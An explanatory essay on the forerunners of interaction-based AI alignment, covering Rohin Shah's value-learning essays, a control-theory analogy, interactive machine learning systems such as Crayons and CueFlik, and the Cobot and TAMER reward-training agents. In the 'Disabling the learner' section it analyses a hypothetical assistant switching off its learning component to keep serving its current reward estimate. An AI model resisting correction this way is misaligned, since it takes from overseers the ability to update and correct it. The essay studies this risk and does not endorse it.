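# Forerunners of interaction-based AI alignment: interactive machine learning, mixed-initiative interfaces and approval-directed agents

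## The proposal: continuing feedback instead of a complete specification of values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. In interaction-based alignment, people keep a system in line with their wishes through continuing feedback, instead of writing a complete specification of those wishes before the system starts work. The researcher Rohin Shah argued for this approach in *Value Learning*, an essay series that began in autumn 2018. Most elements of the approach predate the series. Computer scientists had already trained classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) by repeatedly correcting them, taught software agents with rewards given by a person, and built interfaces that determine when to interrupt the user with a question. In 2014, another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, had proposed agents that take whatever action an overseer would rate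 highest.

### Reward, utility and value

An agent, in this literature, is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that takes it from the current state of affairs to an action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. In the most common version the agent maximises the expected value of

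$$r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A utility function also scores outcomes, but it can score a whole history at once: "the kitchen stayed clean all year" can have a utility even though no single moment settles it. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) treats the two as interchangeable, provided that both may depend on history.

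"Value learning" has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, it means estimating the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards, as in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. In alignment, it means having an AI system infer what people want from data about them, such as their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Soares explained the motive for this in *The Value Learning Problem*. A superintelligent machine would act as its programmers had programmed it, and the program might fit their intentions badly. Perhaps a machine can learn the right specification if nobody can write it by hand.

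In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano described a spectrum of how much a system might learn about a person's values. At the ambitious end, it learns their preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Its subgoals for the coming months and years might look nothing like the person's own. At the narrow end, it learns the person's current subgoals and instrumental values (things they want for the sake of something else), for instance that they are trying to schedule an appointment.

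Shah defines narrow value learning slightly differently from Christiano. In *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), it means producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to suit novel circumstances. A program that only copies a demonstrator qualifies, even if it represents no goals. A reader objected that Christiano's definition would exclude such copying, and Shah replied that both definitions pointed to the same thing. The difference hardly matters for the argument that follows, because on either definition the system has learned something that holds for present circumstances and can go out of date.

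In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah, then a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley, recalled entering the field with the ambitious idea of inferring the correct utility function and optimising it. The method was inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. But behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. If Shah picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he may like oranges and have a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants.

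More observations do not help. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #31*, summarised a formal version of the problem by Stuart Armstrong. Write the person's planning process as $p$, the reward function as $R$ and the resulting policy as $\pi = p(R)$. For every pair $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour there is another, $(-p, -R)$, in which the planner flips the sign of the reward before using it. Both pairs predict the same actions, but a machine that discarded the planner and maximised $-R$ would do the opposite of what the person wants. Assumptions about people can rule out implausible pairs, such as those in which the person is perfectly anti-rational, and Shah's own research tried some. By his account, this worked somewhat better in simplified settings than assuming that people act optimally, but the results were not great.

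Even a correctly inferred utility function might become outdated. In the same interview, Shah imagined a future in which people exist as software and can copy themselves. Under a rule of one vote per person, someone could then make millions of copies of themselves and decide every election. People who sincerely believe in that rule today have never had to consider this case, so a utility function inferred from their present behaviour would still apply the rule where it no longer works well. Shah preferred to build systems that do what people want at the current moment, and to make sure that those systems change as people do.

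### The car without sensors

Shah developed this alternative in the essay *Human-AI Interaction*, dated 15 January 2019 in the link list under *What is ambitious value learning?*. The opening posts of the series had appeared by 5 November 2018, when his newsletter summarised them. The central idea is slightly older than the essay. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute published on 18 December 2018, Shah suggested that control theory might be a way to think about human data.

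The essay opens with a car that must drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, a programmer could compute all the controls in advance by predicting the weather, the movements of every other car, the friction on each stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel. In practice, some prediction will be slightly wrong, and the errors compound. (A heading that is off by one degree puts a car about 1.7 kilometres to the side for every 100 it travels.) Sensors make the job far easier, since the controller only has to notice that the car has drifted and steer it back.

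Engineers call the precomputed plan open-loop control and the corrected one closed-loop, or feedback, control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common hybrid, model predictive control, in which the machine computes a fresh open-loop plan at every step from its latest measured state. A small model shows how much the measurement is worth. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, starting at zero, $u_t$ the steering correction, and $w_t$ a push from the wind that never exceeds some limit $W$:

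$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le W.$$

A controller that can measure $x_t$ sets $u_t = -x_t$, and the car never strays further than $W$ from the centre. Without a sensor, the programmer has to choose every $u_t$ in advance. If the wind then blows steadily at full strength in the direction of the sum of those corrections, the car is at least $TW$ from the centre after $T$ steps. So on a long enough road, every fixed plan fails under some permitted wind. This is the simplest form of Shah's claim about adversaries, that feedback can support a guarantee that planning in advance usually cannot, even in principle.

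Real control theory has much stronger results of the same type. *FaSTrack* (2017) computes, before a flight, how far a machine can stray from a simplified plan, and demonstrates the method on a model of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) in wind. It treats the flight as a pursuit game in which the plan and the wind widen the gap between drone and plan as much as possible, while the controller keeps it as small as possible. The largest gap that can open is the radius of a "safety bubble" that the drone will not leave. *Efficient Computation of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) gives direct evidence on a smaller scale. In a simulated system with random noise in its inputs, the open-loop signal strayed far from the constraints, while the feedback policies still nearly satisfied them.

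In Shah's analogy, ambitious value learning is the car without sensors. It has to settle in advance how to behave in every possible environment, including ones no human has considered. The wind represents new technologies and the changes they cause in what people want, and the sensors represent fresh data about people's wishes.

The analogy is imperfect because a car's sensors track its position on the way to a fixed destination, whereas in alignment, human data are evidence of where the destination is. A system with cameras everywhere and a fixed utility function would get plenty of feedback about the world but none about its goals, which is the kind Shah is asking for.

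The guarantees do not carry over either. *Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions* (2024) explains that the engineer has to specify the limit on the disturbance beforehand, and that a more cautious, higher limit means a larger bubble and fewer usable paths. *FaSTrack* (2021), a paper on the original method, adds that the guarantee assumes perfect sensing and a perfectly accurate model of the vehicle. Nobody has a limit on how far human preferences might move in a century, and people's reports are a poor measure of what they want. Control theory therefore gives Shah a reason to expect feedback to help, but no theorem about how much it would help.

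### What follows from staying narrow

Shah concludes that a system needs a feedback mechanism if it has learned only a person's narrow values and acts on its own for a long time (in reply to a reader, he suggested thinking of centuries). The person's values will change over that period, and unless the system receives information about the change, it will go on serving wishes the person no longer has.

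Shah requires only that an alignment proposal have some way of bringing in information about what people would want in radically different circumstances. Even a scheme that consults simulated, idealised humans has to put them through experiences like those of real people. He says that human data need not steer the system every few steps, and that the mechanism need not be a separate component, since it might arise because keeping up with someone is part of helping them. A machine that keeps asking its user questions is one way to meet the requirement, and Shah recommends it mainly because making the feedback explicit is a good way to ensure that it exists.

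A proponent of ambitious value learning can reject the first step of this argument. Shah conceded in the interview that one could posit one enormous utility function that specifies a person's narrow values in every possible environment. A system that had learned this function would need to observe its environment but would never need to ask anyone what they wanted. The two sides disagree about whether anybody can obtain such a function. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, makes a related point about control: planning a single fixed sequence of actions produces unrealistically pessimistic forecasts because it leaves out the corrections that feedback will make later. By the same reasoning, a designer who expects to hear from people again does not have to decide now what should happen in every possible future.

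Narrow goals are mostly means, and a system may mistake them for ends, a drawback of staying narrow that Shah's essay does not discuss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a three-state example. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an instrumental state with reward −1, reaches a terminal goal with a large reward $M$, and then returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function instead assigns 5 to the instrumental state because people are visibly keen to get there. By that measure, cycling earns about 1.03 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 5, so the agent stays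 there permanently and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for large enough $M$ and small enough $\epsilon$, even a slight mixing of means and ends produces this outcome, and they show that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices mixes the two. The theorem covers only their toy environment and an agent that maximises one fixed reward function forever. Continuing feedback is supposed to prevent an agent from doing that, but this depends on somebody noticing that the agent is stuck and on the agent still being open to correction.

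### Disabling the learner

Shah himself raises that last condition as the main difficulty. The obvious way to build an interactive system is to keep an estimate of the user's reward function, update it as data come in, and choose each action by the current estimate. For example, a household assistant's estimate might give 1 point for each day it serves coffee and nothing for tea. The assistant predicts that its user will switch to tea in ten days and that its estimate will then change to favor tea. By its current estimate, it will earn 10 points over the next hundred days if it leaves its learning component on, and 100 if it switches that component off.

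Disabling the learner is an example of what alignment writers call a convergent instrumental subgoal. The idea comes from Bostrom's (2012) instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping their goals unchanged. Shah adds that the design is odd even apart from the danger, because the system always treats the expected change in its own reward as an obstacle. He also pointed out in the interview that, apart from tampering, a system planning far ahead by its current estimate might make an irreversible change to society before the update arrives.

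The coffee calculation assumes that the system plans beyond its next update and that it models its own learning component as something its actions can affect. Without either assumption, the incentive weakens or disappears. One reader of the essay suggested removing the second by giving the system a model of the world in which its actions cannot influence the feedback it gets. The same reader also proposed making people's disapproval of tampering outweigh anything the system could gain from it. Shah called this promising and said he had not thought of it. *Human-AI Interaction* has no finished solution. Shah's own next step was to make the system uncertain about the reward, so that further human input is worth having, and he left that to the following essay.

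The proposal suggests that the goal should come from the human, as it does in an interactive system. Most of the classic worries about AI concern goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their expected effect on an outcome they are set to bring about. Shah hoped that the human and the AI could together pursue the human's instrumental goals efficiently enough to be economically useful, while the AI alone would pursue nothing. Approval-directed agents, which act on an overseer's predicted ratings, are one attempt at this.

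Shah's earlier *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argues that no theorem shows an intelligent system must have goals of its own. In the discussion beneath it, he sorted systems by where their goals come from. An agent that maximises a known utility function is clearly goal-directed, and a system that maximises no simple function is clearly not. An agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from people falls somewhere in between, because a goal drives its actions but the goal belongs to someone else. Having the assistant in the coffee example pursue a human's goal therefore does not make it safe by itself. As long as it maximises its current estimate of that goal, it behaves like the first kind of agent until the next update. Shah said he did not know how to build the alternative and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

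A reader doubted that the approach would survive competition, since goal-directed agents bring economic efficiency without extra effort and developers of anything else might end up approximating them. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, if its developers can be convinced of the risk. It is far from certain that they can be.

### When people cannot judge, or do not know

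The quality of feedback depends on the people who give it, and more capable AI systems may need answers about situations too complicated for any human to understand. Shah was optimistic about this problem for two reasons. He argued that if only such hard questions remain, people have probably already answered the simple ones and, by doing so, averted the risk of extinction. He also argued that better AI systems can give people better tools for understanding the questions, by doing part of the thinking for them or, more speculatively, by enhancing human brains.

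The reply that relies on tools is the stronger of the two. The other depends on hard questions being less dangerous than easy ones, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. A plan that no human can follow may contain a catastrophic step, and having settled every easy question will not help the person who has to approve the plan.

Shah thinks the driving analogy has an important flaw, because people don't know their own goals. Control theory assumes that someone knows the way to Los Angeles and the car only has to follow it, but with human values, not even the human knows the destination. Feedback may therefore be sincere and still wrong, and a system that influences how people make up their minds can manipulate them without interfering with its own learning component. Shah responds that designers must also manage the process by which people learn what they want, but this doesn't explain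 how to do so. In the interview he said clearly that he wants his values to change as he learns more, but only in ways he would endorse, and the main difficulty is telling those changes from others.

In the discussion of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, one critic argued that every approach with a human in the loop inherits human weaknesses, including corruption and drifting values. Shah answered that a goal-directed system also has to get its goal from humans. The critic replied that the goal could refer to idealised humans, while real humans might become corrupted before they chose to defer to their better selves. Shah granted that a goal-directed AI aimed at idealised humans could solve the problem, and that it was unclear whether the alternative could.

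### Influence and resemblance

Some earlier work resembles Shah's essay without having influenced it, so calling a work an influence requires evidence that Shah cited, named or reprinted it. Christiano's work clearly meets this standard. Shah's series includes essays by other people alongside his own, and one of Christiano's is among the first posts. In the interview, Shah also said he wanted to build on Christiano's account of corrigibility (roughly, an AI that tries to help and leaves people in control).

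Two pieces of work resemble each other if they share a mechanism, whether or not one influenced the other. A classifier that improves when its user corrects it has the kind of feedback loop Shah describes, even if no alignment researcher has heard of it. An earlier date shows only that influence was possible. In intermediate cases, an author names a field but none of its papers. For example, in a later essay on the human's side of the exchange, Shah remarked that the problem was very reminiscent of human-computer interaction. This is good evidence that he saw the resemblance, but weak evidence that any particular experiment in the field changed his mind. An experiment can still be relevant to whether his proposal would work, even if he had not read about it.

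## Training a model by repeated correction

Years before Shah wrote about the car without sensors, researchers in human-computer interaction had developed interactive machine learning, in which a person sees a model's output, corrects it and soon sees the updated result. They used it for tasks as simple as finding a hand in a photograph.

Ordinary training also involves correction, but the cycle is slow. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of the field, describes machine-learning practitioners who clustered proteins for a group of biochemists. At each meeting the biochemists objected to particular results, saying, for example, that two proteins did not belong together. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and brought a new clustering to the next meeting. Frustrated by the delay, they eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many clusterings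 in one sitting.

Amershi and colleagues describe the updates in interactive machine learning as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately after the person's input, in only one aspect and by a small amount. The person can therefore work out what each correction did and steer the model by trial and error without knowing how it works inside. In the course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox adds that the person must intend to teach. By that definition, pressing a "dislike" button to improve a film service's recommendations counts, but making purchases that a program analyses does not.

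### Letting users build the classifier

In one of the earliest systems, the user did most of the work. Ware, Frank and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive machine learning*, had people build decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. In Ware's *userClassifier*, a software package based on this work, the user picks two attributes of the data, looks at a scatter plot of them and draws a polygon around points that seem to belong together. The polygon becomes a branching test in the tree. The user can then divide each branch again on another pair of attributes, or leave it to an algorithm.

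Even users who knew nothing about the subject often built good classifiers this way. These classifiers were competitive with the best algorithms of the time when a few attributes were enough to predict well, but did worse when the answer depended on many attributes interacting. This is unsurprising, since a pattern involving six attributes will rarely show up in a plot of two. Ware and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which a user with expert knowledge did much better than the automatic methods. In an earlier version of the paper, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) called a "symbiosis" between user and algorithm the challenge for the future.

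### Crayons

Amershi and colleagues credit Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction, although Ware's paper of that name had appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* two years earlier. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) proposed a general model in which users train a classifier, view its classifications and correct them. Their *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003) gave a more detailed description of Crayons, the program that embodies this model. Crayons was meant for designers of camera-based interfaces, which need a classifier to pick out the pixels belonging to, for example, a hand. In Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting such a classifier manually could take weeks or months.

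A designer using Crayons loads some photographs and creates a "crayon" for each class, here skin and background. They paint a little of each on the first photograph. The program trains a classifier on the painted pixels and displays its classification of every pixel as a translucent layer over the picture. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels much of the hand as background, so the designer paints skin over the missed parts. The next version finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin. The designer paints background there, and after a few rounds has a working skin classifier. If it later fails in use, the designer can add a picture of the failure and paint corrections on it.

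Every painted pixel is a training example, and each photograph has about 77,000 pixels, so twenty fully painted photographs would supply more than a million examples. In practice the number stayed around 100,000, because designers painted only the places that needed correcting. For each example, the program takes six colour values for the pixel and its neighbours, and adds up the same values over larger squares, up to 27 pixels wide. *Interactive Machine Learning* reports over 150 features per pixel, and the companion paper reports about 175. Any one problem needs only three to fifteen of these features, and the algorithm has to select them.

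Standard methods assumed that an expert had carefully chosen a few features, that data were scarce, and that training could take days if it produced good predictions. But Fails and Olsen wanted Crayons to produce a new classifier within one to three seconds. They rejected neural networks as far too slow to train and chose decision trees, which discard useless features during training.

Even a decision tree was too slow in its usual form. At each branch, the standard algorithm looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. Fails and Olsen searched only the middle 20 per cent of each feature's values. Each cut leaves at most about 60 per cent of the examples on either side, so with 100,000 examples the longest branch has roughly 23 questions, compared with 17 in a perfectly balanced tree. However, the restricted search may miss the best threshold.

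Fails and Olsen accepted a worse tree in exchange for faster training because the designer could make up for its errors by correcting it sooner. When data are scarce, a learner has to get as much as possible out of each example, but in Crayons the designer could produce thousands of new examples with one brushstroke. The most useful examples were those where the classifier was failing. The designer could add them only after seeing the failure, so a slower, more sophisticated algorithm would have delayed them. Fails and Olsen explicitly said that the classifier was meant to quickly reflect the intent a designer expressed in concrete examples, not to predict that intent in new situations. Ambitious value learning depends on such predictions.

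To test Crayons, they labelled every pixel of some training images by hand and asked five briefly trained users to keep correcting their classifiers until these agreed with 98 per cent of the labels. The average time ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and nobody needed more than seven minutes. Users who painted a little and then looked at the result finished sooner than those who painted laboriously before each look. Four of the five said they had concentrated mainly on what the classifier was getting right and wrong.

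Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five people are too few for a statistical test. The weeks or months in the comparison are an estimate from experience, since nobody built the same classifiers by hand under the same conditions. The 98 per cent measures agreement on images the users had in front of them, so it shows that people can quickly remove errors they can see but is little evidence of how the classifiers would do on other photographs.

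### What to show, and how to go back

In Crayons a single glance takes in the whole result. With a thousand images from a web search, somebody has to decide which ones the user should look at. Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008), in *CueFlik*, studied this choice with a program that learns rules for re-ranking search results. A person searching for "mountain" might drag in scenic views as positive examples and reject a film poster and a picture of a dog. The program then scores each image $i$ by

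$$\text{score}(i) = 1 - \frac{d_P(i)}{d_P(i) + d_N(i)}$$

where $d_P(i)$ is the distance to the nearest positive example and $d_N(i)$ the distance to the nearest negative one. An image at distance 1 from a scenic view and 3 from the dog scores 0.75.

CueFlik mostly learns how to measure the distance between images. Two photographs can be alike in colour, texture or overall shape, and a few examples usually fit many different rules. CueFlik adjusts the weight of each kind of similarity so that images with the same label end up close together and images with different labels far apart. If the positive examples are all mostly yellow and share nothing else, and the negative examples are not yellow, CueFlik gives most of the weight to similarity of hue.

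Fogarty and colleagues compared six versions of the interface. They varied whether users saw the entire ranking or only its best and worst matches, and how the program presented images chosen by active learning, in which the program selects the examples for a person to label. People who saw only the best and worst matches trained better rules, with fewer examples and in less time. The active-learning images made no significant difference, although in theory they were the most informative.

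Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011), in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning*, suggest an explanation. The full ranking includes many borderline images, and a user who notices small inconsistencies among them keeps adding labels. The program may then start to learn irrelevant details of those images. In a follow-up experiment, participants often continued training after the rule had stopped improving, and their final rules tended to be worse than their best earlier ones. Many noticed the decline but had no way to return to a better rule.

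Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010), in *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, gave users undo and redo, the ability to remove examples, and a history of earlier versions they could return to. According to the 2011 summary, participants revised their work in 68 per cent of the tasks where they could do so, and ended with better rules in the same amount of time. One participant compared training without revision to typing on a keyboard with no backspace key. The 2010 abstract reports the gain in quality only for difficult concepts.

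People who had the history display, which plotted an estimate of each version's accuracy, spent more time and took more actions without producing better rules. One said, "I wanted the graph to go up instead of concentrating on [the results]". The program calculated the estimate with a standard check, hiding each labelled example in turn and testing whether the others predicted its label. This measures how consistent the user's labels are with one another, not whether the rule picks the images the user wants.

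### More than labels

Crayons and CueFlik learn from labelled examples, which show the program that something is wrong but not why. *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) examined what feedback people would give if nothing restricted them. Thirteen students without a background in computer science received printed emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, each with the folder an algorithm had picked and an explanation of the choice. The students could say or write whatever they thought would improve the sorting.

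Amershi and colleagues later wrote that the study produced about 500 pieces of feedback, which matches the 499 remarks that Stumpf and colleagues coded, including praise and expressions of confusion. Stumpf's team extracted 331 suggested changes from the criticisms and proposals. More than half were for the program to consider different words. Others were to treat a first and last name as a unit, or to file a message under company news because the chairman had sent it. The researchers estimated that existing algorithms could incorporate roughly half of the suggestions. The rest were harder, as the chairman example shows, because an algorithm that processes only the words of one message has no information about who runs the company.

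In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues built an email program in which users could add and delete keywords or increase their weight. They analysed the logs of 30 participants and tested the resulting classifiers on 1,051 other emails. For 60 per cent of participants, this feedback produced a more accurate classifier than a baseline trained only on emails labelled with their correct folders. Results ranged from an improvement of 54 per cent to a loss of 46 per cent. Participants who spent more time on each email tended to do better.

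The program's updates were rapid, but early in training they were far from incremental. One participant's classifier was sorting many of the emails about computer systems correctly until a single further training example made it get almost all of them wrong. The program marked in red every email whose folder had changed, and twelve people complained about what the researchers called the "wall of red". Sixteen complained that the program was learning too little from them. In both cases users could not connect their actions to the results, which small updates are supposed to help them do.

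Explanations can help to restore it. Amershi and colleagues report two experiments by Todd Kulesza and co-workers. In one, users of a music recommender took a 15-minute tutorial on how it worked, and those who learned more about it while using it were more satisfied with its recommendations. Satisfaction is weak evidence here, because people who like a program may also be more willing to learn about it. In the other, users could ask a text classifier why it had put a document in one category rather than another, and then change its reasons. If it associated the word "job" more with news than with résumés, they could correct it by adjusting a bar on a graph.

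Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them ran into barriers. They had trouble choosing which of thousands of words to adjust and understanding why changing one word altered the predictions for apparently unrelated documents. A person can agree with each reason separately and still not foresee their combined effect.

### Teachers who change as they teach

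Fails and Olsen's users painted wherever the classifier had just failed, so each version of the classifier influenced the training data for the next. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) observed much deeper changes in people who used the Wekinator, a program for inventing musical instruments. The user performs gestures and pairs them with sounds, and a neural network learns to fill in the sounds for gestures in between. The user evaluates the instrument by playing it. MIRG's *Reading Group Meeting 27.02.2012* (2012) lists the three groups involved: seven composers who helped refine the program, students who used it for an assignment, and a professional cellist who trained it to recognise the movements of a bow fitted with sensors.

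Amershi and colleagues report that the students learned to spot noise in their examples and to give clearer ones. Some also changed their goals to fit what the program seemed able to learn. When the program could not reliably recognise strokes that the cellist thought of as the same, she discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

From cases like these, Amershi and colleagues conclude that user and learner influence each other so closely that nobody can properly study the system without its user. The observations of musicians make this plausible, but the CueFlik experiments are better evidence, because changing which images people saw changed the quality of the rules they taught while the learning algorithm stayed the same. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) note in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* that researchers often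 test such algorithms on fully labelled data, without human participants. Such tests can measure how much an algorithm gains from well-chosen labels, but they cannot detect when a tired or confused person starts giving bad ones.

How accurately people label data also depends on what the system shows them. The 2014 review cites experiments by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the learner's prediction, but not how uncertain the learner was. Boukhelifa (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, recommends combining tests of the algorithm's behaviour with studies of its users. This seems right, because the algorithm and its users affect each other, so testing them separately is useful but incomplete.

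Success is harder to define when the user changes along with the model. Fails and Olsen's benchmark was a set of hand-labelled images, and in the email studies it was the folders the original owners had chosen. A Wekinator user has only their own satisfaction to go by, and a student who settles for an easier instrument may be satisfied. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that a user's idea of the concept may drift during training, and that training has no clear end point. In a creative task this may be harmless or even welcome.

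The cellist found out something true about her playing, and some of the students gave up part of what they had wanted. A program that learns only from their examples and corrections would treat both as new data. The difference matters a great deal for Shah's proposal, because he wants a system to follow only those changes in people's values that they would endorse.

### Errors that nobody sees

Correction works so well in Crayons because errors are easy to find and the user knows the right answer. A patch of wall labelled "skin" is obvious at a glance. Participants in the email studies were less likely to know the right answer, because they were filing someone else's messages. In the 2008 experiment, their folder choices agreed with the original owner's only 64.2 per cent of the time. In the 2007 study, participants overruled the algorithm for 28 per cent of the emails. They were right to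 do so for 22 per cent of all emails and wrong for 6 per cent.

That was a clear net gain, but only because the algorithms were just 60 and 75 per cent accurate on the full set of emails. If people went on wrongly overruling 6 per cent of all decisions while the algorithm improved, they would eventually do more harm than good. Stumpf and colleagues found that some participants worked through fewer emails when the algorithm was more accurate, and suggested that flaws may become harder to spot as they become rarer. The pattern appeared with only one of the three kinds of explanation and rests on thirteen people, so it is a hypothesis at most.

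The basic difficulty does not depend on that result. Suppose a fraction $e$ of a system's outputs are wrong and its user can recognise a fraction $v$ of the errors. Even if the user finds and fixes every error they can recognise, without introducing new ones,

$$e(1 - v)$$

of the outputs remain wrong. With $e = 0.10$ and $v = 0.8$, that is 2 per cent, and to the user the system now looks flawless. Faster updates would only get them to this point sooner.

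Better displays can raise $v$. In their 2009 study, Amershi and colleagues treated choosing images as a sensor-placement problem, in which a few images must reveal as much as possible about the rest. People trained better rules with these images than with the best and worst matches, but they took longer. However, the method judges which images are representative using the distance measure CueFlik has learned so far. If the rule wrongly ignores texture, the method does not favor images that differ in texture, and the user may never see the mistake.

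Explanations have a similar weakness. Stumpf and colleagues simplified theirs so that people could follow them, and one participant complained that the program had relied on the single word "points". The classifier had used every word in the message, but the explanation showed only the most heavily weighted words that two emails had in common. The participant was correcting a fault in the explanation. A person who cannot see the model's behaviour has no independent way to tell such a fault from a fault in the model.

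Undo does not help with an error that nobody notices, and it restores only the model. A mislabelled pixel on a designer's screen has no consequences, but if a system has already acted on a mistake, reverting to an earlier version may not repair what it changed. Unnoticed errors can also spread into later training. Fails and Olsen suggested that, once a designer was satisfied, a slower and more powerful algorithm could learn from the painted pixels and all the classifications the designer had approved. With photographs of hands, this is a sensible way to get more data. But when people approve outputs they cannot properly check, it would turn every mistake they missed into a training label.

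## Teaching an agent by reward and preference

Designers using Crayons could correct each pixel separately because labelling one pixel does not change the next. An agent's actions affect the situations it faces later, so a move that looks sensible may turn out badly twenty steps on. Reinforcement learning handles such problems, but it normally needs a programmer to write the reward function. In 2000, a group of researchers had the users of an online chat world provide the reward instead.

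### Cobot

LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at the research laboratory Xerox PARC in 1990, is a text-based virtual world where users talk and gesture by typing in shared rooms. Cobot was a program that connected to it like any other user and spent most of its time in a busy public room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe letting users train the program. Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two users to each other, raising a topic from the newspaper or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people who agree with a phrase join in. Users could respond with the commands "reward" and "punish". Hugging Cobot counted as a weaker reward, and spanking it as a weaker punishment.

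Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Isbell and colleagues kept a separate model for each user and mixed the models of whoever was in the room. This made learning faster and stopped the most active trainers from imposing their tastes on everyone else, which mattered because 218 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, "User M", gave it 594 times. Cobot learned hardly any preference among the nine actions for most users, but for User M it learned to choose roll calls 99 per cent of the time, and its behaviour shifted noticeably whenever User M came in.

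Cobot's average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, went down. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. People in LambdaMOO prized novelty and grew bored with things they had enjoyed at first, and once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it. They support the second explanation with User M and another dedicated trainer, who both gave less feedback as Cobot learned their tastes. But boredom would also reduce feedback, and two people are too few to distinguish between the explanations. A system that depends on continuing feedback has the same problem on a larger scale, because a silent user may be content, fed up or no longer there.

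### TAMER

Cobot fed human reward into a standard algorithm as if it had come from the environment. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that feedback from a human trainer is more useful than ordinary reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a good move may arrive long afterwards, and the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier moves led to it. An attentive person can judge the move itself within a second or so, taking its later effects into account, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards.

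TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) therefore only predicts the trainer's next response. Let $H(s,a)$ be the reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate $\hat H$ and takes the action

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a').$$

Christiano later proposed a similar rule for approval-directed agents. In Knox and Stone's implementation, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, where $f$ is a list of numerical features of the move and $w$ a list of weights. When the trainer gives a reward $h$, the agent adjusts the weights in proportion to its error:

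$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\bigl(h - \hat H(s,a)\bigr)\, f(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent expected 0.2 and received 1, its prediction rises for that move and for others with similar features. If the trainer does nothing, the weights stay as they are, since the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. Nor does the agent experiment at random. A trainer who dislikes its favourite move punishes it until another move has a higher prediction. This works as long as the trainer knows which moves are worth trying.

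Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, in which the player fits falling blocks together to complete and clear horizontal lines. Nine people trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment, and four of the nine had no background in computer science. By the third game the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone set this beside published results for programs that had learned without a trainer:

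| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than its rivals, but the best rival eventually played thousands of times better. Knox and Stone suspected that TAMER's performance was limited by how they updated the weights, or by a model too simple to represent the reward function. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. The comparison also counts only the agent's games and leaves out each trainer's practice on two earlier agents. The instructions set aside about 10 minutes for this practice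 and 15 for the experiment. That is still very little human time, but TAMER learned quickly partly because its trainers had already learned how to teach it.

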